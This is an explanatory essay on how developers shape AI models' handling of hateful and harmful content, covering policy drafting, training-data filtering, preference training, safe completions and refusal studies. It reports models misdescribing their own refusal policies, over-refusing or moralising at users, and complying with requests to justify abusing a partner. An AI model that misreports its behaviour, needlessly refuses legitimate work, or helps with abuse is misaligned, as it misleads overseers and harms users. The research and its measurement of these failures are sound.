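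This approach replaced a constitution from 2023. Claude had struggled to apply that constitution's guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* acknowledges that specific rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but says a model can apply them badly in situations that nobody anticipated. For example, a rigid ban on slurs could stop a model from helping a Jewish user report abuse that contained one, while a model that understood the purpose of the ban would help.

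OpenAI replies that if the only rule is "be helpful and safe", the model decides what to refuse. Models also rarely know a user's full situation, so specific rules reduce the variation between similar prompts. This matters for the religious policy because a model given only a principle such as "respect people of all faiths" might write the sketch about bishops and refuse the same sketch about imams. Many people would object to that difference, but it would be hard to prove that either answer broke the principle.

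Detailed rules also go out of date. OpenAI once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training. In August 2026 the company removed outdated guidance written for models that did not reason before answering, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes on that revision and the December 2025 one mention no change to the hate rule.

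In practice, the two companies' documents have a lot in common. The law professor Yuval Shany points out that Anthropic's constitution also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). OpenAI doesn't think explicit rules can capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Fixed rules seem best for levels 2 and 3 of the religious policy, where a lapse does the most damage and annotators can check the output against the text. Satire depends so much on context that a few principles and good examples will probably work better than a longer list of prohibitions.

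### Choosing the categories

Deciding which subjects need a rule comes before drafting one, and it is a moral decision even if it looks technical. The early safety filter for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, mainly blocked sexually explicit pictures and not violence or gore. Solaiman describes this as a normative judgement about the safety of both. The filter might block a nude but allow a mutilated body, which many people would consider worse.

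Other lists reflect different judgements. OpenAI puts erotica and extreme gore under the same rule, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses twelve hazard categories in AILuminate, its benchmark for chatbot safety. They include violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and sexual content, but none is specifically for gore.

The MLCommons hate category covers responses that demean or dehumanise people for characteristics such as religion, so it would catch most of what the religious policy forbids. Its main advantage is that testers can compare systems from different companies on the same terms. But MLCommons designed its categories for scoring responses, so they help a tester identify a violation much more than they help a model write a good sketch about bishops.

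Categories can also be too broad. Solaiman warns that blocking socially sensitive topics can block discussion of entire identity groups, much as Zo refused to discuss a message about being bullied for being Muslim.

### Do models follow the policies they state?

A developer might ask a model to describe its own policy instead of drafting a rule. Mittal's audit *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (April 2026) tested whether such descriptions match what models do.

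Mittal asked four models about 45 categories of harmful request. For each category, a model answered five questions about when it refuses, when it complies and whether the framing of a request matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 then acted as a judge and sorted the answers into four types of rule:

- **Absolute:** the model always refuses.
- **Conditional:** it refuses unless certain conditions apply, such as an educational purpose.
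- **Adaptive:** both conditions and framing, such as a fictional setting, affect its response.
- **Opaque:** the answer is too vague to test.

Mittal started fresh conversations with the models and gave them prompts from three test collections. One was SORRY-Bench, which has 450 harmful prompts and 9,000 variations on them, including slang, misspellings and translations. The audit covered 47,496 observations. Each model's consistency score is the share of testable prompts on which its behavior matched its stated rule, averaged over the categories.

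| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Consistency score | Refused, original SORRY-Bench prompts | Refused, variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

GPT-4.1's stated policy, for example, was to refuse requests for threats and intimidation unconditionally, but it refused only 72 of 207 prompts. The most consistent model was o4-mini, the only one of the four built to reason before answering, but its score leaves out 13 categories for which it gave no usable policy. When Mittal asked about hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. All four models had the same type of rule in just five categories, and they agreed mostly on subjects with strong social consensus.

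The lowest scores were for "religious proselytizing". DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse such requests, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Few people would condemn that post, so the fault was in the stated policy rather than the behaviour. SORRY-Bench counts such posts as harmful, which is itself a moral decision.

The exact scores deserve some caution because all three testable types of rule predict a refusal for every SORRY-Bench prompt. Mittal let models answer that they comply by default, but none of the three types fits that answer. A model could therefore describe its behaviour accurately and still score low, while a model that refused every prompt would score well whatever it had stated.

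The models also received only the name of each category, without a definition. GPT-4.1 stated that it would never give instructions for burglary. It then advised a user on how to convince a neighbour that part of the neighbour's yard was the user's, and the audit counted this as a violation, though the request was dishonest and didn't involve burglary. The missing definition caused the same problem as in the one-line norm about religious groups.

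Another weakness is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models in the audit, although Mittal describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 87% of the rule types, so the overlap probably had little effect on the ranking.

In about 82% of the violations, a model had claimed it would always refuse and then complied. The missing type of rule doesn't explain these cases, so they are fairly strong evidence that models overstate their own strictness. Developers should test a model's description of its policy before using it as documentation.

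The results may not hold for current models. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it kept them available to developers at the time. Mittal also didn't test models against their makers' own policies. OpenAI released a set of tests for compliance with its Model Spec in March 2026, and reports that its models' compliance has broadly improved over time. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI also tends to write the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, so a model may break a rule because it hasn't yet been trained to follow it.

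## Removing unwanted material from training data

A developer with a policy can try to stop a model from learning forbidden material by removing it from the training data. But forbidden slogans also appear in useful history books, and nobody can read hundreds of billions of words to check the context of each slogan, so developers rely on programs to decide what to remove.

The makers of Beam removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes, however, that most pretraining uses simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from certain web addresses or with explicit profanity.

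### Word lists

An address filter drops a page if its site is on a list. This may remove a lot of pornography, but *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that it does not deal with other offensive text across the web. A word blocklist deletes any document that contains a listed word. It takes almost no compute, and its main drawback is that it also deletes good text.

The best-documented case is C4, a collection of English web pages used to train several large models. Its makers took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and deleted every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this cut the collection by 8%, from 395 million pages to 365 million. The amount of text fell by 21%,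 presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. They also estimated each page's variety of English and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The program that identified these varieties was trained on tweets, so the figures are rough, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

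The blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" were not sexual or offensive, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on data filtered this way to do worse on text by and about minorities, and they advise against using blocklists.

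The same list did no better in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. There were only two annotators, both linguistics students, and their sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text could be quite different. The filters also missed much explicit hate speech.

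### Trained filters

A trained filter scores each text or image, and the developer deletes those above a threshold. The filter can take context into account, but someone has to label examples to train it, and running it over a whole dataset takes much more computing power than searching for words on a list.

OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022. Its engineers wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred examples that did or didn't fit it, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifier by having people check pictures it had flagged, which reduced false alarms, and label pictures similar to those it had missed, which reduced misses. For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that would delete too much rather than too little, because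 adding something to a model later is easier than removing it. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted pictures didn't fit any of the specifications.

The filter also removed images of women disproportionately. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6%. In OpenAI's test on an earlier image generator, the prompt "a ceo" produced more men than women before the training data was filtered, and almost only men afterwards. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifier might be biased as well.

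OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI's example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the filtered data. Given equal samples of the filtered and unfiltered data, the classifier should give a dog picture a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered set, which makes its weight 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat picture gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

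With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values. The method only undoes the imbalance the filter added, so the original surplus of male chief executives remains. It also cannot restore anything the filter removed entirely.

Quality filters, which favour text that resembles well-written pages, can have similar side effects without removing much abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a classifier based on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The classifier deleted 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters flagged as harmful. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters may be more responsible than toxicity filters for the lack of such slang in training data.

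### Fingerprints of known illegal images

A developer can find known child sexual abuse images in training data without looking at any image. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files always produce the same string. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, and the developer can check the hashes of the training files against those lists.

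Developers have trained image generators on LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to images that were, or were likely to be, child sexual abuse material. The non-profit LAION, which had used its own filters, immediately withdrew the dataset.

LAION (2024) then obtained 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023, and removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the links were probably dead by then. The two organisations' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the matches, so nearly half came only from Thiel's much shorter list. A list of hashes can identify only images that somebody has already found, and the hashes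 LAION used match only exact copies.

LAION therefore added a trained filter and released two cleaned versions in August 2024. One leaves out images that the filter scored above 0.95 out of 1 if their text also looked suspicious, which removes 65 million images, or 1.1%. The other lowers the threshold to 0.45 to remove most pornography, and loses 3.0%. Neither version changed the models already trained on the old dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel called for the withdrawal of these "tainted models". An older version of Stable Diffusion had remained easily available until that week.

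### Private messages

No lists of digital fingerprints exist for identifying private conversations in training data. Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that played a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early 2021 it caused a scandal with racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. It also gave out people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to The Korea Times (2021).

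Iruda's developer, Scatter Lab, had trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people who had submitted their chats to two of the company's other apps, one of which gave dating advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. It also built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, and Iruda replied by picking one of them. Because its replies were real people's messages, the chatbot could reveal someone's address without having memorised it.

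Deleting names would not have been enough. Scatter Lab had also published 1,431 messages online without surnames, but they still contained 22 given names, 34 locations and details of people's relationships. The South Korean privacy regulator also objected to their publication, and found that a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent.

The regulator imposed a 55.5 million won fine and a 47.8 million won penalty, a total of 103.3 million won, or about $92,900 (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*). That is about 172 won for each person whose messages the company used. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each. It rejected the argument that Scatter Lab had disguised people's identities well enough (Hogan Lovells, *South Korea*). Scatter Lab appealed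 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

A model that writes its own replies can also memorise private material and leak it. Deleting duplicates from the training data reduces this risk. OpenAI found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, all of which had near-copies in the dataset. It removed the near-copies, almost a quarter of the data, and then found no reproductions in a test with 50,000 prompts. People slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

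### Rewriting and labelling

A developer can have a language model rewrite harmful passages instead of deleting them. The new text covers the same subject but is fit to learn from. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites only the toxic parts of a text, which lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL, an old model, from 0.42 to 0.18.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a model rewrite passages with context and explanations. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. They also inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. While the finished model writes, a program can estimate how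 likely the marker is to come next and drop the riskiest continuations.

All this is expensive, since the rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To see which steps helped, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them ordinary safety training. They then trained the models further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken learned refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

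| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All steps, including markers | About 8% |

Deletion alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it, though the narrower range of text may also have contributed. Before the mathematics training, all the models had complied with almost no harmful requests, so the better data mainly made the effects of safety training last longer. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but its results show no increase in a test with 300 harmless requests.

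### Why some toxic data can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the toxic text as it was. They trained small models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the total data. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from ToxiGen, a test about minority groups.

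| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on good answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic but every corrected model less toxic. Steering had the largest effect. It shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) away from a direction associated with toxicity. Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.63 but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

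Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each concept roughly as a direction in its activations, but has more concepts than dimensions, so directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for all j ≠ i

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical vocabulary, for example, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is small. In a toy model, a rare type of data became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. Simple classifiers could also detect toxicity slightly better in the activations of the real models after those models were trained on 4chan posts.

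So filtering can make a base model less toxic but harder to correct. Developers who expect people to use the base model as it is have a good reason to filter, while those who control post-training may do better to keep some toxic text. Both experiments also suggest that a model needs some knowledge of abuse to avoid it. Li and colleagues did not test rewritten text, which might provide that knowledge without making the base model more toxic. Their models were small, and they advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

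How well filtering works also depends on the type of harm. A model can't easily work out how to make a chemical weapon if it has never read about it. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) cites an experiment by Anthropic in which filtering out such material reduced dangerous abilities without lowering scores on standard tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as the safer option for dangerous knowledge while later safeguards remain weak. But filtering is much less likely to remove a model's ability to write insults, because they can be made from common words.

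### Harmless parts, unacceptable combinations

Even a perfect filter would not prevent all unwanted outputs, because models combine what they have learned. A model could learn what a concentration camp looks like from history books and what a holiday advertisement looks like from brochures, then produce a cheerful advertisement for the camp.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how much unsafe output remains after filtering. They trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images and gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe images. With 9.6% unsafe images in the training data, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. With no unsafe images, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe, and removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers lowered this only to 13.6%. Harmless prompts produced unsafe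 images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data.

Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to the model's ability to combine safe images. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. It worked best against nudity and sexual content, which a model must be trained on to generate. It had no clear effect on hateful pictures, which are often offensive because of what the scene means.

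Because models can combine concepts they learned separately, removing illegal images does not prevent a model from generating child abuse material either. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Because of ethical and legal limits on testing for abuse material, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. The best detection method found 94% of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. They concluded that such filtering gives limited protection if the developer keeps the weights private and none if it publishes them. The filtered models also had trouble generating playgrounds, as well as young women when asked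 for a "woman" or a "mother".

Later training can unintentionally undo part of the benefit of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, its share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. A developer who filters the pretraining data therefore needs to test the model again after post-training.

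## Training a model to decline or to answer differently

A base model only continues text, no matter what a developer removes from its training data. During post-training, it learns to decline a request for racist abuse or to offer something better. Developers usually base this training on both people's preferences and written rules.

### Learning from preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

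OpenAI then trained a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single score r for each answer. It predicts the annotators' choices with this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training reduces −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is large when the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher score.

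A reward model learns which of two answers people like better, but no particular score means "acceptable". Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same number to every score leaves the comparisons between answers unchanged. If both answers to a prompt are racist, the less racist one still gets the higher score.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

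E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. π is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the model now writes. β sets the size of the penalty for moving. For example, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 2.3β points, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

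The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the annotators' rankings, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike anything they ranked. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that happen to score well.

It also means that training of this kind reduces bad answers without abolishing them. The model that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

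π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model answers a prompt abusively 10% of the time and politely otherwise, and the abusive answer scores 2 points lower. With β = 1, a perfectly trained model would still be abusive 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.5, it would be abusive 0.2% of the time, and no finite score would bring the rate to zero.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, although GPT-3 has 175 billion. The effect on toxic text was much smaller. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness in training, so the model mostly learned to follow instructions.

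It also learned the preferences of a particular group. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by annotators whose rankings they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other annotators. The drop is small, but all these people did the same kind of work for the same company.

A single score also hides splits like the one described earlier, where 26% of all people object to an output but 90% of the smaller group do. If the people who object prefer a milder answer and everyone else prefers the original, the reward model will score the original about 1 point higher, and the last step of training will make the original more common.

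Preference training is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of post-training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A program can't check in the same way whether a joke demeans Hindus, so developers still depend on somebody's judgement for social norms.

### Training on written rules

Rankings are slow to collect, and they don't record why an annotator preferred an answer. If the developer changes its policy, some of the old rankings will be wrong and nobody will know which. So developers also use a model to judge answers against the written policy.

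Anthropic's version of this is Constitutional AI, which was also used in the experiment with rules drafted by the public. A model compares answers according to a written principle, and its choices replace many of the annotators' rankings. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method splits a policy into clauses and gives feedback on each. For the religious policy drafted earlier, one clause might cover whether the answer uses a slur, and another whether it names the source of a quotation.

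In both cases the rules shape the training, but the model never has to consult them. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about the rules before it answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) outline the procedure in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*:

1. The developer adds the relevant part of the policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
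3. Another model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers.
4. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer anyway.

After many examples, the model can recall the policy without seeing it. A round of reinforcement learning follows.

The public-drafting experiment is good evidence that the content of the rules matters, since changing only the list of principles changed the model's behaviour. The evidence that reasoning about the rules helps a model follow them is less direct. The reasoning model in Mittal's audit kept closest to its stated policy, but it also differed from the other three models in many other ways.

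Reasoning also helps only if the model recognises that a rule applies. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason about the policy, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise. When the request was worded more bluntly, o3 cited the policy in its reasoning and refused.

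### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

OpenAI's response to this problem was to judge the answer instead of the request. In the training method it calls safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, each answer to a sensitive prompt receives the reward

r = h · s

The safety score s runs from 0 (a severe or definite policy violation) to 1 (full compliance). The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a good alternative.

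OpenAI multiplies a response's helpfulness and safety scores to get its reward, so helpfulness can't make up for a violation. Suppose a user asks for a sketch that presents Catholics as inferior. The sketch might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. Averaging the scores would give 0.5. A flat "I can't help with that" might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0.1. An answer that declines and offers a sketch about greedy bishops might get 0.6.

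Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. They gave both models about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT use and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. On openly malicious prompts, safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

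Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. The human reviewers' judgments are therefore more persuasive. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
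| Same model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. When the new models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

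The evidence is weaker for the outputs that most offend people. More than half of the 9,000 prompts concerned illegal activity, including all the ones that human reviewers saw. Automatic grading did show better handling of malicious requests for hateful content. But the method works best when only the details are dangerous and a general answer is still useful. A racial insult or a fake nude of a classmate has no harmless general version, so the method can improve only the refusal of such requests.

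*ALTSTEER*, a paper from August 2026, aims to keep the refusal in place while steering the model's answer towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### What the system cards of 2026 report

Developers publish a system card with most major releases, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the share of safe completions as its main measure. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all the safety categories. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings. OpenAI ran these tests without outside filters, so they show the effect of training. It built the prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the results are useful for comparing models but can't be used to estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

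OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply different limits depending on the user's age. If a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the model is stricter about subjects such as sexual content and gore, and it will not engage in romantic roleplay. A single fixed refusal boundary cannot follow social norms for both adults and children, because those norms differ on what each group may read.

Anthropic's cards show more uneven progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 reliably gave harmless answers to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than its predecessor did, such as by asking what a document is for before writing it. But in tests of hacking-related requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also refused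 harmless ones more often. Better training has eased the trade-off between under-blocking and over-blocking, but reducing one can still increase the other.

### How models refuse

A refusal also conveys a message to the person who asked. To study this, Li, Wang and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models for their taxonomy of refusals, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026). They classified each response in three stages: whether the model complied, what reason it gave if it did not, and how it worded the refusal.

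The models declined 77% of the time and complied fully or partly 21% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, a separate filter blocked the request. Models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. The refusals gave four kinds of reason, illustrated here with invented replies to a request for a demeaning joke about Hindus:

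| Reason | Possible wording | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "That joke would demean people for their faith." | 70% |
| None | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Company rules | "My guidelines don't allow this." | 6% |
| Inability | "As an AI, I have no sense of humour." | 1% |

Older models mostly refused without giving a reason. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, whereas the newer Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92%. About 90% of all refusals stated outright that the model would not do the task, and none used a softening phrase such as "I'm not sure I can". Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided an alternative in 39%.

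The 39% figure is less certain than those for reasons or apologies. GPT-5.5 did the large-scale classification and agreed with human annotators on this feature in 83% of test cases, compared with 97% for apologies.

Li and colleagues did not ask users about these refusals, but they summarise earlier studies of how users react to being refused. Users found brief denials more frustrating and less appropriate than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. They also disliked unexplained refusals more than replies that gave safe, general information. These findings support the idea behind safe completions, although a refusal can be right even if users dislike it.

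Moral criticism is riskier than a plain explanation because refusals are sometimes mistaken. If a teacher asks for Nazi propaganda to use in a lesson, a refusal wastes a minute, and adding a lecture on hatred also insults the teacher. The problem is worse for people in distress. About 40% of refusals of prompts about suicide and self-harm described what the user wanted as wrong, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude. Sympathy can also come across as criticism. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested seeing a mental health professional, which Li and colleagues consider an implied accusation.

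A refusal should probably name the rule in one sentence, avoid commenting on the user's character, and offer an alternative if a good one exists. Policies rarely cover how to word a refusal, but a developer can add these requirements to the rules and reward the model for following them in training.

### Requests for abusive messages to a partner

A high overall refusal rate can hide a weakness in one kind of situation. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) looked for such a weakness using requests to justify the digital abuse of women.

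Each prompt asked for a short text in which a man justifies his behaviour. The researchers varied four details: his relationship to the woman (five options, from wife to stranger), the abuse (sharing intimate images, tracking her, sexual harassment or threats), whether she had ever consented, and how she had resisted. This gave 320 scenarios, each worded five ways, so every system received 1,600 prompts, all in English and on 21 December 2025.

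| System | Refused | Complied with a warning | Complied without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 43 | 11 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 13 | 1,573 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% | 5 | 1,589 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% | 3 | 1,594 |
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0.0% | 0 | 1,600 |

The gap between the systems is very large, though all six are able to refuse. When the researchers added a preamble saying the request was under evaluation against an EU directive on violence against women, all six refused almost everything. Without the preamble, four of them seem to have treated the prompts as ordinary creative writing. Some users, such as novelists or people who train counsellors, would have good reasons for such a request. Lyu and colleagues did not check the companies' policies, so their figures do not show how much of the compliance was under-blocking in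 the strict sense.

The failures of the two stricter systems are harder to defend. Lyu and colleagues identify the stated relationship as the strongest predictor of the remaining failures. Claude complied with 30 of 320 prompts about a wife or live-in partner but only one of 320 about a stranger. ChatGPT complied with 49 about a wife or live-in partner, 61 about another long-term partner and 11 about a stranger.

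They then tested it directly with 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a phrase such as "my wife" or "a woman I barely know". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the phrase described a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. Since nothing else changed, the phrase caused the difference. These ratios do not describe ordinary use, though, because the pairs came mainly from the kinds of scenario that had already caused failures.

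Other details mattered too, perhaps about as much. Of Claude's 54 failures, 37 involved tracking, which its answers often described as openness between partners. ChatGPT complied 82 times when the woman had stopped replying and 9 times when she had told the man to stop. The number rose to 36 when she had blocked him or seen a lawyer, even though that should be the clearest warning.

A likely explanation is that models learned from text in which couples willingly share passwords and locations, so the same act looks less alarming between partners. Examples of abuse by strangers may also have been more common in safety training. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer could address both by training and testing the model on pairs of requests that differ only in whether they say "wife" or "stranger", with the same answer required for each.

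Criticising the output had no lasting effect. The systems always agreed when the researchers told them that an answer was harmful. But when the researchers sent the same prompts in new conversations later that day, Claude complied again with 52 of the 54 prompts and ChatGPT with 137 of 142. A conversation does not change a model's weights, so only the developer can make a correction last.

### Why training is not enough on its own

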